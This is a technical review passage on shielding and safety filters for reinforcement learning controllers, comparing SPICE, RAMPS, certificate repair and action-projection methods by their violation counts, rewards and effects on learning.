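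The "safest behaviour" in this definition is a policy, which chooses each action after observing the current state. The shield therefore orders ∃ and ∀ so that actions can respond to earlier chance events. Even over a long horizon, it doesn't require one fixed plan that works whatever chance events occur.

The horizon mattered most in two of the environments, crossroads and gravity. In crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other earns more but can lead to an unsafe state. In gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

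| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, no horizon up to 75 helped, but a horizon of 100 eliminated the problem. Testing only horizons from 6 to 75 would have suggested that the horizon made no difference. In the gravity environment, safety improved gradually as the horizon grew, but the agent lost nearly all its reward.

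Results varied much less in the other three environments. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, episodes end after 20 steps, so all horizons from 25 upwards gave the same result. In the other two, the share of unsafe episodes stayed between about 3 and 5 per cent at every horizon.

Much of the lost reward in the gravity environment seems to come from uncertainty about the model. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the shield the true probabilities, with a horizon of 100, the reward was 19.86 and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With estimated probabilities, the reward was 8.27 at a similar level of safety. The shield with estimated probabilities allows the agent to react, but it assumes the worst probabilities at every step, which makes a long horizon more restrictive, much as tightening does in SPICE and RAMPS.

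## How well do these shields work in experiments?

In simulations, SPICE and RAMPS both had fewer violations during training than most competing methods, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task. In the 2023 study of SPICE, two of the ten tasks account for nearly all of its average advantage over a learned safety critic.

### SPICE on ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues took their ten tasks from the earlier study of Revel. Three are adaptive cruise control, a pendulum and a car climbing out of a valley, and the other seven come from robotics. The researchers trained on each task with nine random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), used a horizon of five steps and stopped every run after 48 hours.

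One competitor was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no shield and no model of the environment. It limits each policy update to try to keep the expected cost below a threshold. The other, CSC-MBPO, uses a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the long-term danger of an action. If the critic rejects an action, the method draws new ones from the policy until the critic accepts one.

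The original code for the critic wasn't available, so Anderson and colleagues wrote their own version by replacing the shield in SPICE with a critic. The two methods are otherwise the same, so this comparison shows the shield's effect more clearly than the one with CPO, which also learns its policy differently. They left out a third competitor, MPC-RCE, which completed an average of only 162 episodes in two days.

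The table shows the violations during training. The last column divides the critic's count by SPICE's.

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE | Critic ÷ SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 | 0.48 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 | 0.90 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 | 398 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Noisy road 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 | 1.19 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 | 62 |
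| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 | 0.95 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 | 2.16 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Road 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 | 1.56 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on eight tasks, and neither had any on the other two. Compared with the critic, SPICE did better on five tasks and worse on three.

### Where the 89 and 73 per cent come from

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89 per cent compared with CPO and 73 per cent compared with the critic. These averages come from geometric means of the ratios for each task. The total number of violations was 66 per cent lower than with CPO and 44 per cent lower than with the critic. For the critic, we multiply the eight ratios in the last column and take the eighth root, which gives 3.77, so SPICE had 1/3.77, or about 27 per cent, as many violations as the critic on a typical task. The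 two tasks without violations are left out because zero divided by zero is undefined.

A geometric mean gives every task the same weight, so a task with thousands of violations doesn't outweigh one with dozens. But it is very sensitive to counts near zero. Two more violations on the obstacle task would have lowered the 73 per cent figure to 71, as would doubling SPICE's 1,861 violations on the second obstacle task.

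SPICE's advantage over the critic is concentrated in two tasks, mountain car and obstacle, where the ratios are 398 and 62. The ratios for the other six tasks lie between 0.48 and 2.16. Excluding mountain car and obstacle lowers the mean ratio from 3.77 to 1.09, which puts SPICE only 8 per cent below the critic. The advantage over CPO is broader, since excluding the same two tasks lowers that mean ratio from 9.48 to 2.78, which still puts SPICE 64 per cent below CPO.

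The two tasks still matter, since a drop from 2,389 violations to 6 is what a designer wants from a shield. But the average is a poor forecast for a new task, where SPICE might eliminate nearly all violations or make little difference. The table also doesn't show the spread between the nine runs, so a small difference such as 31 against 37 could be chance.

Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the critic did better on cruise control, car racing and the second obstacle task. SPICE's linear approximation can introduce a large error, and SPICE looks only five steps ahead, while the critic learns to predict danger much further ahead. They didn't test the two explanations separately. On cruise control, very long horizons led to more violations, so a longer horizon would probably not be enough without a better approximation.

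Policies trained with SPICE earned about as much reward as those trained with the critic, and in most tasks nearly as much as those trained with CPO. Anderson and colleagues plot these results and describe the loss of reward as relatively modest.

They also compared the policies partway through training on a task where a robot must reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. After 300 episodes, they sampled 100 trajectories from each method and plotted the worst one. SPICE's worst trajectory was safe, so all 100 were, while the worst trajectories from CPO and the critic were unsafe. SPICE's result is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 2 or 3 per cent.

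### RAMPS on legged robots

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks. The robots are a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and the humanoid with 348 state variables. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

Three of the competitors, SauteRL, CUP and P3O, have no shield and treat safety as a limit on cost. For all the competing methods, a violation ended the episode and reduced the reward by 100. The three unshielded methods learned neither safe nor effective policies when Ambadkar and colleagues gave them the cost signal without this penalty.

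The comparison includes two versions of SPICE, one with a linear model (L) and one with the Koopman model (K) from RAMPS. In a student abstract on the same work, Ambadkar and colleagues explain that they replaced SPICE's own piecewise linear model to make the comparison fair. The table gives violations during training. "Failed" means training stopped or the policy never completed a safe episode.

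| Method | Humanoid | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 319 ± 106 | 1,221 ± 203 | 183 ± 25 | 703 ± 78 | 91 ± 22 |
| CUP | 172 ± 90 | 1,883 ± 221 | 122 ± 22 | 673 ± 63 | 184 ± 225 |
| P3O | 183 ± 45 | 1,481 ± 446 | 185 ± 8 | 620 ± 6 | 173 ± 166 |
| SPICE + L | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | 495 ± 128 |
| SPICE + K | Failed | Failed | 169 ± 70 | 459 ± 105 | 87 ± 8 |
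| RAMPS + L, PPO | 137 ± 134 | 162 ± 42 | 7 ± 7 | 193 ± 44 | 69 ± 6 |
| RAMPS + K, PPO | 154 ± 25 | 111 ± 23 | 26 ± 17 | 172 ± 15 | 53 ± 6 |
| RAMPS + K, SAC | 11 ± 7 | 242 ± 38 | 21 ± 4 | 49 ± 10 | 25 ± 26 |

Every version of RAMPS averaged fewer violations than every competitor on every task. If we pick the best version for each task, RAMPS had 73 to 94 per cent fewer violations than the best unshielded method. But a designer has to choose a version before seeing the results. The Koopman version with PPO, for example, had 91 per cent fewer violations on the ant but only 10 per cent fewer on the humanoid.

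On the humanoid, results for both PPO versions of RAMPS overlap with those of the unshielded methods. RAMPS + L had 137 violations with a spread of 134, and CUP had 172 with a spread of 90, so these numbers don't establish that RAMPS is safer there. RAMPS with SAC did clearly better, with 11 violations, but none of the unshielded methods uses SAC, so part of that improvement may come from the learning algorithm. SAC isn't always safer, since it had the most violations of the three RAMPS versions on the ant.

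SPICE with a linear model failed on all four robots and had more violations on the pendulum than any other method. With the Koopman model, it completed training on the hopper and the cheetah but failed on the ant and the humanoid. The pendulum violation counts of 1,211 in the 2023 study and 495 in the 2026 study aren't comparable, because the two teams used different training set-ups.

Ambadkar and colleagues also tried four other methods, including the safety critic and the dynamic version of model predictive shielding. On the robots, these methods had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps and never trained stably. The table therefore omits the safety critic, SPICE's closest competitor in 2023.

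RAMPS earned about as much reward as the unshielded methods and often more. Its cumulative violations also levelled off early in training, while those of the other methods often kept rising, so its totals overstate how often it failed later on.

### Twenty-one limits at once

In a harder test, Ambadkar and colleagues limited 21 of the humanoid's velocities at once, 3 for its overall movement and 18 for its joints. RAMPS had 256 violations, and the unshielded methods had more than 3,000. RAMPS also reached a reward of about 5,000, compared with about 500 for the others.

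This is stronger evidence for RAMPS on the humanoid than the main table, because the gap is more than tenfold. It also makes the shield's QP larger, since the QP grows with the number of limits. But if a violation ended the episode for the unshielded methods, as in the main experiments, they got less reward partly because their episodes were short.

### Calculation time

The RAMPS shield averaged 0.23 milliseconds per step on the pendulum and 0.40 milliseconds on the ant. At 0.40 milliseconds, it could check 2,500 actions per second, far more than most robots need.

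These are averages, but a controller with a fixed deadline must meet it even on the slowest step. RAMPS can solve up to three QPs in one step while it searches for a horizon, and some QPs can take longer to solve than others.

Some of the computation also happens outside the normal control loop. In *RAMPS*, the documentation for the code, Ambadkar describes an "expensive, one-time pre-computation" that builds the constraints after each model update. During training in a simulator, the system can wait for this to finish. A real robot that updates its model while moving would have to run it on another processor and keep using the old shield until the new one is ready.

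Anderson and colleagues give no comparable times for SPICE. They report only that solving one QP for each piece of the safe region was fast enough to collect training data.

### Does accounting for error explain RAMPS's lead?

When both methods used PPO and the same type of Koopman model, RAMPS had 39 per cent fewer violations than SPICE on the pendulum, 63 per cent fewer on the hopper and 85 per cent fewer on the cheetah. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how RAMPS explicitly accounts for model error. They write that methods like SPICE typically need a highly accurate model.

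But SPICE also accounts for model error, by substituting the worst case, which gives the same tightening as in RAMPS. With the same model, the same ε and λ = 0, both shields would impose the same inequalities from the first step that an action can affect. Removing the tightening from RAMPS caused continuous violations, but since both shields use it, the tightening alone can't explain RAMPS's lead over SPICE.

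The two methods may differ in how they choose ε. RAMPS measures it on held-out transitions, while Anderson and colleagues describe calculating it from the Taylor approximation, which leaves out the learned model's own error. If SPICE + K used this calculation, its ε could be far too small. A Koopman model is already linear in its longer list of numbers, so a linear approximation there has no error, and ε would be zero. RAMPS's lead would then come from a better estimate of ε, not from a new way of using it.

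There are several other differences:

| | SPICE | RAMPS |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Always five steps | Longest workable horizon, up to five steps |
| Approach to a limit | Any speed, if the next five states are safe | Rate limit set by λ |
| Model in the original design | New approximation at every step | One linear model until the next refit |
| Without a solution | Simple backup controller | Shorter horizons, then a backup policy |
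| Policy training in the original design | SAC, with 70 simulated episodes for every 10 real ones | PPO or SAC inside the shielded loop |
| QP solver | CVXOPT | OSQP |

SPICE's fixed five-step horizon is a plausible cause of its failures on the ant and the humanoid. As in the doubling system, it may leave an unstable robot without any acceptable plan, while RAMPS would switch to a shorter horizon. SPICE's training method could also have contributed, because the policy does most of its practice in a model of the robot, and a poor model of a walking robot would mislead it.

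The choice of model also made a large difference for SPICE. On the pendulum, replacing its linear model with the Koopman model (SPICE + K) reduced violations from 495 to 87. Switching from SPICE + K to RAMPS + K with PPO reduced them only to 53. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that RAMPS's effectiveness doesn't depend solely on the accuracy of its model, and the good results of RAMPS + L, which uses a linear model, support this.

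The RAMPS ablations change one setting at a time, so they show which parts RAMPS needs. Explaining its lead over SPICE would take a different experiment that starts with SPICE + K and adds RAMPS features one at a time, beginning with the estimate of ε and the adjustable horizon.

Greg Anderson is an author of both studies. This makes a careless implementation of SPICE in the 2026 comparison less likely, but also means the two studies are not independent evidence for this approach.

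### Repairing a certificate instead of shielding

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares shielding with a different remedy for cases where a new obstacle appears after a policy has been proved safe.

Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state. At each step under the policy, B can be at most λ times its previous value, where λ is between 0 and 1. For example, if B is −2 and λ is 0.5, the next value is at most −1. B therefore never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. RAMPS enforces a similar decay condition by changing the policy's actions, whereas here the designer proves in advance that the policy always satisfies the condition.

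A new obstacle invalidates the certificate. The repair method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves everything outside the box unchanged. Inside the box, it first keeps the policy fixed and solves a linear program to adjust only the last layer of the neural network that represents B. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both for this box. It then checks that B still behaves correctly when the system enters or leaves the box.

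The shield in this comparison was the dynamic model predictive shield of Banerjee and colleagues, which searches for a path from which a fixed backup policy can still recover. It doesn't use weakest preconditions, so the results don't show how well SPICE or RAMPS works.

Lv and colleagues ran both methods 200 times on each of four tasks, with one, two and three new obstacles. The tasks were two nonlinear control problems (B1 and B2), mountain car and a pendulum. The table gives the results for three obstacles, with repair before the slash and shielding after it. The last column is calculated from the total times, assuming that shielding takes equally long in every run.

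| Task | Successful runs | Average reward | Total time (s) | Runs before repair is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 100% / 97% | 54.59 / 51.30 | 95.7 / 573.2 | 34 |
| B2 | 100% / 99% | 94.70 / 93.05 | 115.4 / 158.6 | 146 |
| Mountain car | 100% / 100% | 93.55 / 92.73 | 379.3 / 1,010.0 | 76 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 100% | −175.92 / −199.5 | 1,101.5 / 1,841.0 | 120 |

Repair earned more reward and took less total time than the shield in all twelve combinations of task and number of obstacles. The shield changed the policy's action between 241 and 5,789 times per 200 runs, and had to intervene again whenever the system met the same obstacle. The shield's success rate fell below 100 per cent in only two combinations, both with three obstacles. Lv and colleagues don't say whether the unsuccessful runs ended in collisions.

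Repair takes time at the start, while shielding adds time to every run, so which is faster depends on how often the system runs after a change. Over 30 runs, the shield would have been faster in all twelve combinations. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion to lasting changes, and they do not claim "uniform superiority over shielding".

The advantage might also be smaller against a faster shield. At 0.40 milliseconds per step, RAMPS would need 80 seconds for 200 runs of 1,000 steps. SPICE could handle a new obstacle without changing the policy, by removing the obstacle from the safe region and dividing the rest into polyhedra. RAMPS as published would have more trouble, because it uses a single polyhedron, which can't surround an obstacle. Nobody has yet compared repair with either shield.

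Repair is also more demanding, because it needs a model of the system and a policy with a valid certificate, which took between 617 and 1,260 seconds to compute for these tasks. Lv and colleagues don't deal with model errors or noisy measurements, although they suggest that enlarging the obstacle could account for known bounds on such errors. SPICE and RAMPS learn their models, so they have to handle model errors.

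### Hardware, attackers and rare failures

All three studies were run in simulation. Physical robots also have delayed commands, worn parts and faulty sensors, any of which can break a shield's assumptions. None of the studies included an attacker who alters sensor readings or pushes the system towards states where the model is poor. Random training runs may seldom visit such states, so a low violation count is weak evidence of how a shield would perform against an attacker who seeks them out.

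The studies are also too small to detect very rare failures. If a system completes 200 runs without a failure, as the repaired systems did, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, a designer would need about three million failure-free runs.

SPICE and RAMPS are far from that level during training. The example command in the RAMPS documentation trains the cheetah for a million steps. If the study trained for as long, 26 violations is one in about 38,000 steps, or roughly one every half hour if each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The rate should be lower late in training, since violations levelled off, but the tables don't report finished policies separately.

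The counts also do not reflect how severe each violation is. A robot that exceeds a speed limit by 1 per cent adds one violation, as does a robot that exceeds it by 50 per cent. A shield with fewer violations could therefore still allow the more dangerous ones, and detecting this would require measuring the size of each violation.

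## What does the shield do to the policy's learning?

A shield changes the experience a policy learns from. The system may execute a different action from the one the policy proposed, and the reward depends on the executed action. If the learning algorithm handles this mismatch badly, the policy can stop improving.

### Which action the learner records

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. With a shield, the designer must decide whether the critic evaluates proposed or executed actions.

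*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy with a shield that substitutes the closest safe action. The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment. The learner then records the proposed action with the reward and next state that followed, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. The designer can instead make the shield the last layer of the policy. The learner then records the executed action, and the critic learns only about safe actions. To improve the policy, the algorithm must also compute how the executed action would change if the proposal changed slightly, which means differentiating the solution of the shield's QP.

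Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whichever action the learner records. For some algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. This is true of A2C because it draws its actions at random and its critic evaluates only states. The choice does affect learning in algorithms such as TD3, which has a deterministic policy and a critic that evaluates actions.

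Kushwaha and Biron warn against a common setup in which the critic trains on executed actions but the policy learns from the critic's estimates for proposed actions. Whenever the shield intervenes, the policy relies on estimates for actions the critic was not trained on. This setup also slowed their training about sixfold, because each of the critic's training targets required solving another quadratic program (QP).

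### Action aliasing

When the car that can brake is moving at a speed of 0.9, the shield allows accelerations of up to 0.9. Proposals of 1, 2 and 5 all lead to an acceleration of 0.9, the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Suppose the shield caps acceleration at 0.9, and 0.5 would earn the most reward. A policy that proposes 0.8 can discover that 0.7 is better, but one that proposes 2 can't learn from small changes, because 1.9 and 2.1 are both executed as 0.9. If the shield is part of the environment, an accurate critic has zero gradient for proposals above 0.9. If the shield is the policy's last layer, the critic has a nonzero gradient at 0.9, but the chain rule multiplies it by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. That rate is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so the policy's gradient is still zero when it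 proposes 2.

When an action consists of several numbers, usually only part of the gradient disappears. If two numbers must add up to at most 1, the shield replaces both (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) with (0.5, 0.5), but it replaces (1.1, 0.9) with (0.6, 0.4). The policy can therefore still learn which point on the boundary is best, but not that a point further inside would be better. At a corner where two limits meet, the whole gradient can vanish.

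Random exploration helps if it is wide enough. If the car's policy draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, about 14 per cent fall below 0.9 and reveal the difference, but practically none do if the standard deviation is 0.1.

Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm when the shield is the policy's last layer, because the gradient it removes is then exactly zero in every update. When the shield is part of the environment, the critic has to learn its effect from data, so the critic is only approximately flat and its errors may leave a usable gradient. They tested this on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles and building energy management, with seven training runs per setting. With TD3, treating the shield as part of the environment worked clearly better than using it as the last layer on three tasks and about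 equally well on the pendulum. Several runs with the shield as the last layer never converged. With A2C, the two approaches gave the same results, as expected from the theory.

### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes, such as

w‖u* − u₀‖²,

where u* is the proposed action, u₀ is the executed one and w is a weight. With w = 1, the car's proposal of 2 costs 1.21 and a proposal of 1.9 costs 1, so the policy again has a reason to move towards the limit.

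A penalty in the reward also makes the policy account for later corrections. In the earlier example, two proposals of 1 lead to corrections of 0.1 and then 1 if there is no model error, for a total penalty of 1.01. If the policy proposes 0.4 and then 1, the shield cuts only the second, to 0.5, and the penalty is 0.25. The policy can therefore learn to approach the limit more gently, which the shield's QP doesn't encourage.

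When the shield is the last layer, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing gradient. Designers can instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's training objective, but this moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set, where the correction reaches zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties for a proposed action, which can also move proposals further inside the set.

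Both remedies improved TD3 on all four tasks, and on each task at least one of them matched or beat a penalised shield in the environment. However, they took 3 to 12 times as much computation. The penalty weight also has to be chosen carefully, because large weights made the version with the shield in the environment considerably worse on the pendulum. With A2C, every remedy slightly reduced the return on the navigation task.

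Kushwaha and Biron found that a learned critic doesn't always avoid aliasing, even with the shield in the environment. Before they added a penalty, 4 of their 10 CartPole runs never learned the task; their returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

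All four runs recovered fully with a penalty of w = 0.3, but one recovered only partially with w = 1. In the mixed approach, which trains the critic on executed actions, 1 of 10 runs still stalled despite the penalty, and that run's policy broke a protected limit in 92 per cent of test episodes.

### Why PPO can become unstable

Ambadkar and colleagues report that PPO was unstable when they trained the simulated humanoid under RAMPS, while SAC was generally more reliable. They think this is because PPO is sensitive to any difference between proposed and executed actions. Their evidence comes from earlier studies, in which just blocking invalid actions could make PPO's policy change abruptly and its training collapse.

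PPO keeps its updates small by comparing how likely each recorded action is under the new policy and the old one. This can fail if the learner records the executed action as though the policy had chosen it. Suppose the car's policy draws accelerations with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and an update moves the mean to 1.95. A proposal of 2 becomes 0.88 times as likely, but the executed acceleration of 0.9, which the old policy would almost never have drawn, becomes about 216 times as likely. PPO typically limits this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so such records distort the update or contribute nothing to it.

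Recording the proposal avoids this problem but brings back aliasing. Even an action's physical limits can hurt learning. Kushwaha and Biron drew PPO's actions from a Beta distribution, which never leaves the permitted range. When they replaced it with a normal distribution and clipped the actions, the average return for CartPole stabilisation fell from 136 to 58.

### What SPICE's convergence theorem leaves over

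SPICE doesn't quite fit either approach. In Anderson and colleagues' algorithm, the shield acts in the real episodes, while the policy improves in the learned model. If the simulated episodes run without the shield, they have no aliasing, but the policy also doesn't learn from them what the shield will change.

Their Theorem 2 compares the best safe policy with the average shielded policy over T rounds of training. The difference in return, called the regret, is at most of the order of

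σ√(1/T + εₚ) + β + Lζ + εₘ + ε_π.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| σ | Random variation in the estimated gradient |
| εₚ | Bias from using the shield's projection in place of an exact learning step |
| β | Bias from estimating the gradient with samples |
| L | How strongly the return can react to a change of policy |
| ζ | How often the shield changes an action |
| εₘ | How far the model differs from the real system |
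| ε_π | How far the policy that gathers data differs from the policy in training |

Only the 1/T term shrinks automatically as training continues. If σ is 1 and εₚ is 0.01, the square root is 0.141 after 100 rounds and 0.1005 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. The appendix introduces the theorem with the words "SPICE converges to an optimal safe policy", but the bound implies this only if all the other terms also go to zero.

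More data may reduce εₘ, but only as far as a piecewise linear model can match the real system. Both ζ and ε_π depend on the shield. SPICE gathers data with the shielded policy but trains the unshielded one. In a state where the shield changes every proposal, the two policies have no action in common, so ε_π reaches its maximum of 1. The algorithm does not penalise corrections, so ζ need not fall unless the reward favours safe behaviour.

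The proof also treats the policies as a vector space in which all distances are bounded. These assumptions conflict, because doubling a nonzero vector repeatedly makes its length exceed any bound. Presumably Anderson and colleagues mean a bounded subset of a vector space.

A large ζ doesn't prove that the shielded policy is poor, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the regret. Suppose the best safe behaviour is to drive as close to the speed limit as the shield allows, and the policy always proposes full acceleration. The shield may change every proposal even though the resulting driving is optimal.

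### A perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that frequent corrections need not reduce the achievable return. The paper's perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest control-invariant set of safe states, and replaces every other action with one that keeps it there.

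If training starts inside the set, the system stays safe whatever the policy proposes. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges here if it still explores enough. The best policy it can find, when executed through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. The proof relies on the filter's possible outputs in each state being exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best proposal and letting the filter correct it therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action directly.

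This applies to the end of successful training, so it doesn't rule out Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs, in which the learner never got near the best policy.

A finite-horizon shield with a learned model fails several of the theorem's conditions:

- It can be too permissive. The five-step shield let the car coast towards the wall until it could no longer stop, so it allowed the car to leave the largest control-invariant set.
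- It can also be too strict, for example if ε is much larger than the real errors, if λ forbids a safe approach to a limit, or if SPICE rejects a path because it changes pieces. If the best safe policy needs one of these actions, no amount of training under the shield will recover the lost return.
- It changes during training. Each refit of the model or of ε alters the effect of the same proposal, while the theorem requires a fixed filter. RAMPS's variable horizon is not a problem in itself, because with a fixed model the state determines the horizon.
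- It isn't available from the start, since SPICE's first epoch has no shield.

If a designer stops refitting the model, the policy again learns in a fixed environment. The proof's argument then applies, so the best policy earns the highest return the shield permits, which may be less than the highest safe return. If the shield is too permissive, the policy may also earn some of that return unsafely.

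Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two driving tasks, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. Their filters relied on a safety policy that had trained for two million steps in a simulator, while the driving policies trained for 100,000 to 150,000 steps. SPICE and RAMPS are designed to avoid such preparation.

### Is the policy still safe without the shield?

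The theorem requires the same shield after training because the policy may never have learned to be safe. A car policy that always proposes an acceleration of 1 can drive well under a shield. Without the shield, a car at a speed of 0.99 would reach about 1.09 at the next step and 1.19 at the one after.

A penalty on corrections should prevent this in principle. If the shield is fixed and the policy proposes exactly the actions the shield would have executed, the system behaves as before but incurs no penalty. With any positive penalty weight, the best policy therefore needs no corrections, and removing the shield would not change the system's behavior, although training only approximates this policy.

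Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC policies with the filter and the penalty, then switched the filter off. The table gives the share of episodes in which a policy broke a limit the filter was meant to enforce. The last column shows ordinary SAC policies, which never had a filter, on a separate set of test episodes.

| Task | Filter on | Filter removed | Trained without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, stabilisation | 0.0% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
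| CartPole, tracking | 0.0% | 15.3% | 58.0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, stabilisation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 0.4% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Quadrotor 3D, stabilisation | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The quadrotor policies had largely learned to stay safe without the filter, but the CartPole policies still depended on it. In CartPole stabilisation, the filter changed only 1.8 per cent of actions, yet nearly a third of episodes became unsafe without it. A low correction rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy no longer needs its shield.

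The learning algorithm also mattered. PPO policies trained with the filter were unsafe without it in 37 per cent of episodes on 2D quadrotor tracking and 54 per cent on CartPole tracking. When the filter was removed from SAC policies for the two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, at least 80 per cent of episodes were unsafe. The filter had hardly helped on Walker, where 79.7 per cent of episodes were unsafe even with it on, but on HalfCheetah removing it raised the share from 28.0 to 83.6 per cent.

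These results are for a filter that looks one step ahead. The violation counts for SPICE and RAMPS come from training with the shield on, so they don't show how safe the policies would be without it.
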